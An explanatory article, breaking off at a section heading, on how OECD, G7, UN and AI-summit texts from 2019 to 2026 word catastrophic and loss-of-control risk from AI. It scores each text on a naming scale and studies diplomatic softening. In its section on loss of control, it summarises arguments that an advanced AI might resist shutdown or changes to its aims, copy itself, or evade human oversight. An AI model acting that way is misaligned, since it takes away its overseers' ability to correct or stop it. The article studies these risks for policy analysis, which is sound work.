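# How intergovernmental AI texts word catastrophic risk, and why they soften it

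## What kinds of international AI text are there, and what counts as naming catastrophic risk?

Since 2019, governments have jointly adopted a growing number of recommendations, resolutions, communiqués and summit declarations on artificial intelligence (AI). Over the same period, a number of prominent scientists and company heads have warned that AI could kill very large numbers of people, escape human control, or cause human extinction. Most of the joint texts only hint at these possibilities or leave them out, but a few mention them outright. Explaining the difference requires knowing which bodies write the texts, who endorses the wording of each, and what a sentence must contain to count as naming a catastrophe.

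### The bodies and what they can adopt

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. Their ambassadors make up its governing Council, and the European Union (EU) takes part in its work. The OECD's *Members and partners* lists China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as "key partners", which join policy discussions without being members. The Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not binding. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the Council revised it in November 2023 and May 2024. Non-members can also sign up to it, and after the second revision the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU. The Group of Twenty (G20), a forum of large economies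 that includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation in June 2019.

The Group of Seven (G7) is smaller and much looser. Its members are the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the EU participates fully. The group has no charter or secretariat, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations. The presidency rotates every year, and the country holding it sets the agenda. Ministers and envoys work out the policy before the leaders arrive. Summits usually produce a communiqué, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 summit ended with a joint one, and in 2026 the group issued several separate statements instead.

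The G7's main work on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its presidency in 2023. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan has also built a Friends Group, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes as a voluntary framework of countries that support the spirit of the process. The group had 66 members by March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). It adopts an action plan, which is also voluntary. The code of conduct is voluntary for companies too, and the ministry's *News & Updates* page describes a reporting framework for checking on developers "who voluntarily commit to it".

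All 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) sit in its General Assembly, whose resolutions are recommendations on nearly every subject. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*, a reference entry from Médecins Sans Frontières, lists the exceptions: the UN's regular budget, elections to UN councils, and the admission, suspension or expulsion of members. None of these covers AI policy. The Assembly can also create bodies, and in August 2025 it created two for AI, a scientific panel and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

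The AI summits are the hardest of these venues to classify because they have no founding treaty or fixed membership. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The host decides whom to invite and guides the drafting of a declaration, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley declaration, including China and the United States. A government that dislikes the text can decline, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris.

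Many other organisations have also written on AI. Those listed in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, include the League of Arab States, the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and UNESCO, whose members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

Nearly all of these texts are nonbinding, so they create political expectations but no legal duty. A government that ignores an OECD Recommendation breaks no law, but it does go back on what the OECD calls "a political commitment" and falls short of the expectation that adherents will do their best. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* says that G7 decisions likewise have no legal force but carry considerable political weight because of the size of the members' economies.

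The lack of legal force gives each objecting state more leverage over a text's wording, even though governments might be expected to write more boldly when no court can hold them to the words. *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a UN guide for people who run simulated UN conferences, explains that because the General Assembly cannot compel states to act, the best way to get a resolution carried out is to have every state accept the same text. Roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions now pass by consensus, that is, without a vote.

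### Who answers for the words

Two documents can carry the same logo and have entirely different authors. Five kinds are worth keeping apart.

A negotiated text is one whose wording governments agree among themselves, such as an Assembly resolution, a G7 communiqué or a summit declaration. The governments answer for it jointly, so in practice no single government answers for any particular phrase. Consensus requires less than unanimity. Under the United Nations guide, states can let a resolution pass while holding reservations about parts of it, and can explain those reservations afterwards. Consensus requires only that no state finds the text bad enough to demand a vote. A resolution that doesn't mention extinction is therefore decent evidence of what 193 governments could all tolerate, but poor evidence of what any one of them, such as the Brazilian or British government, believes about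 extinction.

In an expert report, the writers take personal responsibility for the content, even when governments commissioned it. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio, who chaired the 2024 interim edition, credits it to more than 70 experts, 32 of them nominated by countries, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The 2026 edition had over 100 independent authors and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing from BISI, a London research institute.

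The UN now has an equivalent, the 40-member scientific panel that the General Assembly created. The panel's first report came out in July 2026, and the UN released a personal message from the two co-chairs alongside it. A report by 40 people is also a compromise, and its leaders may want to add something in their own voices.

Even here, independence is limited, because governments write the terms of reference. They asked that the 2024 interim report make no policy recommendations, so the lack of any does not show what it would have recommended otherwise.

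Secretariat reports, written by the permanent staff of an international organisation, fall somewhere between the first two kinds. The OECD's digital economy series, which includes *Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies*, contains policy reports that a committee of the organisation must declassify before publication, and occasional working papers that share early findings. According to the front matter of the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Public Governance Committee approved the paper on 11 June 2024 and the Secretariat prepared it for publication. Member governments did not negotiate each line, but their delegates had a chance to stop the paper. Some secretariat work relies heavily on outsiders, such as the standing group of experts on AI's future that staff drew on for the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits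 and policy imperatives* (2024).

A similar kind of text is the paper that a host government circulates before a summit. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper on the risks of the most capable models, with a notice that it "does not represent government policy".

A meeting issues a chair's summary when nobody has negotiated a joint text or when the attempt has failed. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, and closed with a Co-Chairs' Summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), a notice from a civil-society project on digital policy, the summary covers the main discussions and "emerging areas of convergence". The chairs decide what counts as convergence. Delegations need not agree with the summary, and none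 has signed it.

A leader's speech has the simplest authorship of all. The Secretary-General launched the UN scientific panel's first report on 1 July 2026 with remarks recorded in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He was speaking for his office, and no member state had to approve his wording.

These differences matter because mild wording needs a different explanation in each kind of text. Explaining a mild resolution means finding out who objected during the negotiation, what they wanted in exchange, and what earlier wording was available to copy. If an expert report is mild, a government's objection cannot be the direct cause. More likely causes are limited evidence, disagreement among the authors, or a narrow remit. A mild secretariat report could have either kind of cause, because its authors know that a committee of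 governments will read it first.

Softening can therefore be judged only by comparing a draft with the final version of the same text, or successive texts of the same kind. The popular comparison between an alarming speech by the Secretary-General and a bland Assembly resolution doesn't show that the UN watered down its position, because the speech is one official's words and the resolution had to be tolerable to 193 governments.

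A single file can contain more than one kind of text. The official copy of the OECD Recommendation opens with several pages of background on its history and revisions, which, according to a notice on the cover, do not necessarily reflect the views of member countries. The part that the governments adopted starts at the words "THE COUNCIL", so a search of the whole file for "safety" will pick up phrases that ministers did not approve.

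### Catastrophic, existential, out of control

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, on the order of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Existential risk is the most severe kind of catastrophic risk: the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. By these definitions, most catastrophic risks are not existential. For example, a pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic, but humanity would recover from it.

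In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reviewed writing from both sides of the debate and found that most of it used labels for severe AI risk inconsistently. An article by Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. A widely read overview by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors uses two of these terms without distinguishing them. Some critics of the idea of AI existential risk also conflate "existential threats" with "long-term risks". To address this, Swoboda and colleagues reserve "existential" mainly for extinction. The older philosophical usage is broader and also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

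A deeper disagreement concerns speed. The philosopher Toby Ord treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this leaves out a second route, which she calls accumulative. She describes smaller AI-driven disruptions, such as floods of false content, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers, wearing down institutions and markets over years until a modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse. If she is right, a declaration that raises concerns about disinformation and public trust already addresses contributors to existential risk, whether or not its drafters intended it to.

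Disinformation and displaced workers also belong to a third category, present harms, which AI already causes. Other standard examples are fraud and discrimination by biased systems. Most writers contrast these harms with catastrophe, and some critics hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. Kasirzadeh's argument is largely an attempt to reconnect present harms with catastrophe.

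Loss of control is a different sort of term, since it describes how things might go wrong and leaves open how bad the result would be. It means a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual reasoning for why this could happen:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do, so a capable system may end up pursuing something slightly or badly different.
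- Staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so such a system is likely to resist when its makers try to shut it down or change its aims.
- If the system is also far more capable than the people trying to correct it, they may never regain control.

Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control and lists both beside other routes to catastrophe, such as chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. The outcomes of losing control can range from a runaway program wrecking one company's servers to a system disempowering humanity. Drafters can therefore write about weakened human control at some length without saying what would follow from it.

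### The naming levels

The rough scale below helps compare texts of such different lengths and styles. It is this reference's own, and governments do not use it when drafting. All the example sentences are invented.

| Level | What the text names | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No risk | "Our countries will work together to bring the benefits of AI to all." |
| 1 | Risks in general | "AI offers great opportunities and also poses risks that we must manage." |
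| 2 | A mechanism, without the outcome | "Highly capable systems may act in ways that people cannot easily oversee or correct." |
| 3 | Catastrophic harm | "Advanced AI could cause a disaster in which millions of people die." |
| 4 | Extinction or existential risk | "Advanced AI could lead to the extinction of humanity." |

A text gets the level of its strongest sentence. Hedges such as "could" or "potentially" do not lower the score, because almost every sentence about the future has one. A list of present harms is level 1, however long it is, because the scale measures how close a text comes to naming catastrophe. A reference to AI helping people make biological weapons is level 2 if it doesn't include how many people might die.

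The scale rates only what a text explicitly says. A paragraph on disinformation and public trust is level 1, even if Kasirzadeh could use the accumulative view to build an existential scenario from it. If such scenarios counted, nearly every text would reach level 4 and the scale would be useless.

The steps on the scale are not equal in size. The step from 2 to 3 is probably the clearest, because a drafter has either stated a catastrophic outcome or avoided it. The step from 3 to 4 is less clear, because even specialists use "existential" loosely, and a minister who signs a text containing the word may mean only "very bad". The scale also does not measure emphasis, so one phrase in a preamble scores the same as a chapter.

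A low score is not in itself a fault. A resolution about AI in schools doesn't need to mention extinction. Many informed people also think the strongest claims are wrong. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who in 2024 described the idea that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity as "very unlikely and speculative". A drafter who shares her view would consider a level 1 sentence more accurate than a stronger one.

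## Which texts named catastrophic risk, and which did not?

Governments negotiated the thirteen texts below between May 2019 and June 2026. Only the Bletchley Declaration describes harm from AI as possibly catastrophic, which puts it at level 3. None of the texts mentions human extinction or existential risk from AI, so none reaches level 4. Most are at level 1, and the New Delhi declaration is at level 0.

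| Date | Text | Parties | How they adopted it | Strongest statement of outcome | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD members | Council meeting of ministers | Unreasonable safety risks | 1 |
| 30 Oct 2023 | Hiroshima principles and code of conduct | G7, including the EU | Leaders' joint statement | A chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city" | 2 |
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Endorsement at the summit | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 3 |
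| 21 Mar 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/265 | 193 UN members | Without a vote | "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors" | 1 |
| 3 May 2024 | OECD AI Principles, revised | OECD members | Council meeting of ministers | "undue harm" | 1 |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Agreement among leaders | "broad range of risks" | 1 |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Agreement among ministers | "severe risks" from weapons and from systems that evade oversight | 2 |
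| 22 Sept 2024 | Global Digital Compact | 193 UN members | Without a vote | New risks for humanity, some of them not yet known | 1 |
| 10–11 Feb 2025 | Paris statement | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Signature at the summit | Risks to "information integrity" | 1 |
| 17 June 2025 | G7 statement on AI for prosperity | G7, including the EU | Agreement among leaders | "risks of disruption and exclusion" | 1 |
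| 26 Aug 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | 193 UN members | Without a vote | Risks in general, as a subject for study | 1 |
| 18–19 Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Endorsement after the summit | None | 0 |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 growth statement, Evian | G7, including the EU | Agreement among leaders | "potential risks arising from artificial intelligence" | 1 |

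### From the OECD principles to Bletchley

The earliest text, which OECD ministers adopted in May 2019, is also one of the most calmly worded. The OECD says more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions and universities did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. The preamble concerns AI's uneven effects on jobs, competition, inequality, democracy and privacy. Ministers conceded that the implications of future AI "may be hard to foresee" but did not elaborate. They set roughly the same safety standard that regulators apply to household appliances, asking that AI systems work properly without posing unreasonable risks.

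In 2024, ministers added that if a system risks "causing undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or retire it safely. The revised text comes close to level 2 but stays at level 1, because ministers did not suggest that a system might evade these controls.

The G7 was much more specific. On 30 October 2023 its leaders welcomed two documents from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. In their own text, the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders referred only to "the need to manage risks" and to protect individuals, society and shared principles. The code, by contrast, includes a list of dangers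 for developers to test for:

- help with developing or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination, disinformation and violations of privacy
- an event that sets off a "chain reaction with considerable negative effects"

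The chain reaction could affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. Level 2 seems the safer reading, because the drafters specified how large an area could be affected but not how severely. The sentence could describe either a city-wide power cut or the destruction of the city. There is a case for level 3, since a large city can hold ten million people.

Two days after the G7 leaders' statement, the British government opened its summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and these 28 countries:

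- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Kingdom
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile, the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea
- **The Middle East and Africa:** Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

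The declaration opens with the opportunities of AI, turns to everyday risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and reaches frontier AI in its fourth paragraph. There the governments express particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. They then make the strongest statement in any of the thirteen texts: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attribute this harm to "the most significant capabilities" of frontier models, not to AI in general.

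The main qualification is "potential for", which commits the signatories only to the view that such harm could happen, not to any estimate of how likely it is. A government that put the chance at one in a million could sign the sentence as honestly as one that put it at one in ten. "Even" places catastrophe at the far end of a range that begins with serious harm, so a sceptical minister could read the sentence as mostly about serious harm. The governments also did not define "catastrophic" or mention deaths or a collapse of social order.

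It still scores a 3, though only barely, because the scale ignores hedges and the governments stated an outcome, whereas the G7 had named only the area that might be harmed. The governments covered accidents as well as attacks by including the word "unintentional", which a government worried only about terrorists could have asked to leave out.

### Two months in 2024

On 21 March, less than five months after Bletchley, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The United States led the drafting, and 55 countries sponsored the version it circulated on 11 March. By adoption, the resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors, according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*.

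*Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024) lists the dangers of AI in one long paragraph. AI could slow progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, widen digital divides, entrench inequality, lead to discrimination, damage the integrity of information, undercut human rights and increase the "potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". The resolution does not define "compound threats". It attributes all of these dangers to "improper or malicious" conduct by people, such as deploying a system without adequate safeguards, whereas the Bletchley governments had attributed catastrophic harm to what the models can do.

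The resolution is firmer on human rights, where the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. That is stronger than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, where governments mostly resolved to study and cooperate, but the naming level does not measure this kind of strength.

The US ambassador used a stronger word than the resolution when she introduced it. She told the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges". Her example was deepfakes that could damage political debate, so she probably did not mean extinction. Unlike the resolution, her speech needed approval only from her own government.

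Two months later, the AI summit in Seoul produced two main texts a day apart, both available in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, a level 1 text, on 21 May. It refers to a "broad range of risks" and gives safety the same prominence as innovation and inclusivity. An annex on safety science adds plans to share information and monitor incidents, but does not name a harmful outcome.

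Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day and wrote a much more concrete statement. They recognised that frontier models could pose "severe risks" by giving non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or by being able or inclined to evade human oversight. They also planned to identify thresholds above which risks would count as severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The British government put this plan first in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

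The Seoul ministerial statement is level 2 because it uses "severe" without stating a consequence. Its wording on outcomes is weaker than that of the Bletchley text, which is level 3. But a safety engineer would probably find the Seoul text more useful, because it identifies particular capabilities to measure and a threshold that governments intended to set.

The difference between the two Seoul texts is also hard to explain by group size alone. The leaders of the United States and nine close partners signed the text with the weaker wording. The larger group, which agreed to the stronger wording, included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Compared with the Bletchley list, it lacked Brazil, China and Ireland and had gained Mexico and New Zealand. China's absence may have made the stronger statement easier to agree on, but China had accepted "catastrophic" six months earlier.

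### From the Global Digital Compact to New Delhi

The Global Digital Compact is a UN framework for digital cooperation, and AI is one of its five objectives. The General Assembly adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it, member states acknowledged that emerging technologies bring new risks for humanity, some not yet fully known. This wording is broad enough to cover almost any risk, so the Compact is level 1. It also committed governments to an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

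The Pact itself uses stronger language. In its opening paragraphs, member states warn of rising catastrophic and existential risks, many of them caused by human choices, but they do not use those words about AI. So 193 governments accepted the words in a general warning, and the difficulty must be in applying them to AI.

The Paris statement followed in February 2025. It lists priorities such as wider access, open models, jobs and energy use (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety. The only risks they named were those "to information integrity", a present harm, which they promised to keep addressing. This puts the statement at level 1.

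The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU member states had unanimously approved the statement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened. For them, the summit was an occasion to publish wording they had already accepted. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris, including China, India, France and Japan. They had accepted a sentence about catastrophic harm fifteen months earlier and now accepted a text without one. A government's willingness to sign strong wording once therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will insist on later. None of the 22 had to renounce the earlier sentence, so their signatures in Paris don't show that any of them had changed its mind.

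The G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, that June and issued a statement on "AI for prosperity". The English text (G7, 2025) uses the word "risks" once, in a sentence about developing countries' fears of "disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", so part of the danger it describes is having too little AI. The leaders also acknowledged challenges for labour markets and promised to limit "negative externalities", an economist's term for harms to third parties. Two of the four uses of that phrase concern energy. Near the end, the statement mentions the Hiroshima code as something that could help small businesses trust AI products.

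On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, setting out how the panel and the dialogue promised in the Compact would work. The text is procedural and mostly covers membership, meetings and reports. The Assembly asked the panel to assess research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and did not list the risks itself. Level 1 is therefore easy to defend, because the Assembly had some reason not to state conclusions about a danger it had just asked scientists to assess.

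No such reason applies to the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. The official text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". It comes closest in its section on secure and trusted AI, where the participants noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley, governments had written that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The New Delhi sentence has "security aspects" in place of "risks" and "important" in place of "especially urgent". The two sentences are otherwise similar enough to suggest that the later one was adapted from the earlier, though only the drafters could confirm it.

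Observers expected the New Delhi Declaration on the Friday, but it appeared late on the Saturday, with American and Chinese endorsement, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Fortune counted 88 endorsers, the embassy's list has 89 (87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency), and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The embassy's list includes 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Paris statement, endorsed this weaker text.

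### What a text's scope rules out

Some omissions follow from governments' agreement to discuss only non-military AI. The Assembly limited resolution 78/265 to AI systems "in the non-military domain" and set the same limit in resolution 79/325. A note in the Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), restricts the statement to civil uses of AI. According to the note, the earlier summits took the same approach.

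Drafters limited to civilian AI cannot easily mention several of the most discussed routes to mass death, such as autonomous weapons, AI in nuclear command, or two armies' systems escalating a crisis faster than officers can follow. They can still mention a terrorist using a commercial chatbot to design a pathogen, or a company losing control of its own model, because both involve civilian AI. If the note in the Paris statement is right about the earlier summits, the Bletchley governments wrote "catastrophic" under the same restriction. The restriction can therefore explain why a text omits military risks, but other catastrophic risks must have been left out for some other reason.

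In Seoul, ministers recognised a duty to establish frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. Read literally, that wording excludes a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

A text's stated purpose can limit what it covers as much as a formal exclusion can. The Assembly took up resolution 78/265 under an agenda item on economic and social development, and its title ends with the words "for sustainable development". The first danger the resolution mentions is therefore a delay in reaching development goals. G7 leaders writing about prosperity will naturally turn to small businesses and electricity. The participants in New Delhi organised their text around seven pillars, including skills, science and access to computing, and only one of these had an obvious place for a warning, whereas the Bletchley summit had AI safety in its name.

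It is hard to say how much of the variation scope explains, because a host that expects a fight over catastrophic risk can avoid it by announcing a summit about something else. Then no delegate has to strike out a strong phrase, and comparing drafts will not reveal any softening. The Seoul texts give a partial check, because the leaders and ministers met a day apart at the same summit, with the same three themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity, and their texts still ended up at different levels.

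### The high point of 2023 and 2024, and what followed it

From top to bottom, the levels in the table are 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The OECD was already at level 1 four years before Bletchley, so a history that begins at Bletchley will misleadingly show a steady decline. All three texts above level 1 date from a period of less than seven months, between 30 October 2023 and 22 May 2024. During those months, many of the same governments also accepted level 1 wording in New York and at the OECD.

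All three UN General Assembly texts are at level 1, so the UN's wording was never strong and has not weakened. The OECD has also stayed at level 1, though its revised version is slightly firmer than the original. The summ(it) texts fell from 3 at Bletchley to 2 in Seoul, counting the stronger Seoul text, then to 1 in Paris and 0 in New Delhi. The G7 texts fell from 2 in 2023 to 1 in 2025 and 2026.

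The summit series is the best evidence that wording softened from earlier texts to later ones, since each summit presented itself as a successor to the last. But there were only four summits, and the host, agenda and list of endorsers changed every time. The number of endorsers grew from 29 at Bletchley to 89 in New Delhi. Any of these changes could have softened the wording.

The G7 summit at Evian in June 2026 shows how far a group's discussions can differ from its texts. Three days before the summit, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes a session on the last day with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. The agenda included access to frontier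 models, cyberterrorism and national security.

The G7 leaders issued nine texts at the summit, none devoted to AI. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counted 182 commitments in these texts, which every G7 leader accepted. In the statement on growth, the leaders acknowledged the "rapid advancement" of frontier models and asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss "potential risks", including those in the financial sector. They also asked the group's cyber experts to share more information. The contrast does not prove that anyone removed stronger wording, because a discussion isn't a draft.

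Strong wording came back in September 2026, when a limited group of national leaders issued a call outside the universal bodies. The G7's digital ministers also took up the subject more directly that autumn, meeting online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair then issued a statement on frontier AI safety, with a specialist high-level group among the options. The chair's statement is not in the table, which covers only negotiated texts.

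At their November meeting in Paris, the G7 foreign ministers warned in a joint text that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and other crimes, as reported in Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). Criminals already do this, so the warning is level 1.

A separate declaration, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), was published the same month, on 9 November. Its title refers to safety and security, whereas the title of the February 2025 Paris summit statement referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The new title names no outcome, so it scores nothing on the scale. The opening lines are as hopeful as those of most earlier texts and express a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

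## What phrases were used in place of "catastrophe" and "loss of control"?

Governments addressed the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system in at least four of the thirteen texts, but they did not use the words "loss of control" in any of the four. They used milder or vaguer phrases instead. Some of these phrases hide the danger from readers who don't already know what to look for. Others replace it with a different subject. A few describe it fairly precisely in dry, technical language, and it would be a mistake to count those as evasions.

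### Constructive ambiguity

In diplomacy, constructive ambiguity means deliberately choosing wording that parties can read differently. *Constructive Ambiguity in Middle East Peacemaking*, an article from the Center for Israel Education, describes how negotiators use it for issues they cannot resolve. Each side accepts the same wording and keeps its earlier position.

According to Joel Singer's paper on Israeli-Arab peace talks, which Law for Palestine summarises, negotiators use ambiguity only for the few points left after two earlier steps. They first clear up differences that come only from how each side phrased its proposal. They then compromise on many points of substance, using words that mean the same thing to both sides.

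Singer's distinction between compromise and ambiguity is useful for reading the AI texts. Suppose one government wants "catastrophic", another wants no adjective, and they settle on "severe". This is an ordinary compromise if both understand "severe" the same way. The word is ambiguous only if they would give different accounts of what they had signed.

In the UN climate convention, for example, countries agreed that developed countries "should take the lead". According to *Global Climate Change Governance*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, they disagreed about whether the reason was historical responsibility, greater capability or both. Historical responsibility would keep the duty with the countries that emitted most in the past, while capability could pass it to any country that becomes rich enough. The wording fits either reason, so countries could sign without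 settling the disagreement.

Susan Biniaz, a lead US climate negotiator for more than three decades, collected many such devices in *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (2016). Some split the difference between opposing views, and others are purely "optical fixes". Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown* cites her examples of added footnotes and the passive voice.

Troitskiy argues in *When is 'Enough' Enough* that ambiguity can help to close a deal, drawing on cases that include the Iran nuclear agreement. But Dajani, in *Forty Years Without Resolve*, blames the ambiguities of Resolution 242, the Security Council's 1967 text on the Arab-Israeli conflict, for confusion about what a party had agreed to by accepting it.

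### Phrases that hide the danger

The governments at Bletchley wrote that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Specialists will recognise in the phrase the usual account of how people could lose control of an advanced system, in which its goals diverge from its makers' intentions and they cannot correct it. Most other readers will probably picture a chatbot that ignores an instruction, and a sceptical government can say that it acknowledged only that risk.

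The British hosts had used plainer wording. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit*, listed two areas of focus, "misuse risks" and "loss of control risks", and traced the second to advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". The governments' sentence has the same pair in the same order and also mentions alignment, but it has "issues" instead of "loss". The introduction was not a draft of the declaration, so the comparison doesn't show that any delegation removed the word. But the two passages are similar enough that the hosts' phrase looks like the starting point.

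The phrase "loss of control" was also used at the summit. On 1 November, the day the countries agreed the declaration, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo chaired a roundtable called "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The UK government published two documents on the summit that no other government had to sign. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries, which state that the models of the time posed no existential risk but that there was too little evidence to rule out an "existential threat" from future ones. The summaries also raise the possibility of pausing some frontier development. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) places the potential for loss of control among "the most extreme risks of all".

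The commitments that accompany the phrase "issues of control" are light, and a government could arguably meet them by sending a delegation to the next summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments resolved to work together to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act". They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans for preventing "issues of control".

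The OECD's phrase "undesired behaviour" comes from the clause on overriding, repairing or retiring a system that ministers added in May 2024. In a report to the ministers nine days before the adoption, the OECD (2024) said it was proposing the clause because of the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which the report called a key topic at Bletchley and at the summits to come.

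Ministers adopted the clause almost word for word but left out the reason for it, although this Recommendation, unlike some, has a long preamble of reasons, most beginning with "RECOGNISING". The OECD's background note, now printed before the text, says only that the new clause addresses "safety concerns".

Anyone who has read the report to ministers knows that the clause is about losing control, but other readers could take "undesired behaviour" to mean something as minor as a delivery robot blocking the pavement, and a sceptical government is free to interpret it that way. The clause still has some substance, since a person afraid of losing control would want a reliable way to switch a system off. But the ministers wrote that mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate", without saying who should build them, although they had given the duty to "AI actors" in several neighbouring clauses.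 This omission has much the same effect as the passive voice in Biniaz's catalogue, because it lets every adherent assume that the job belongs to someone else.

### Phrases that change the subject

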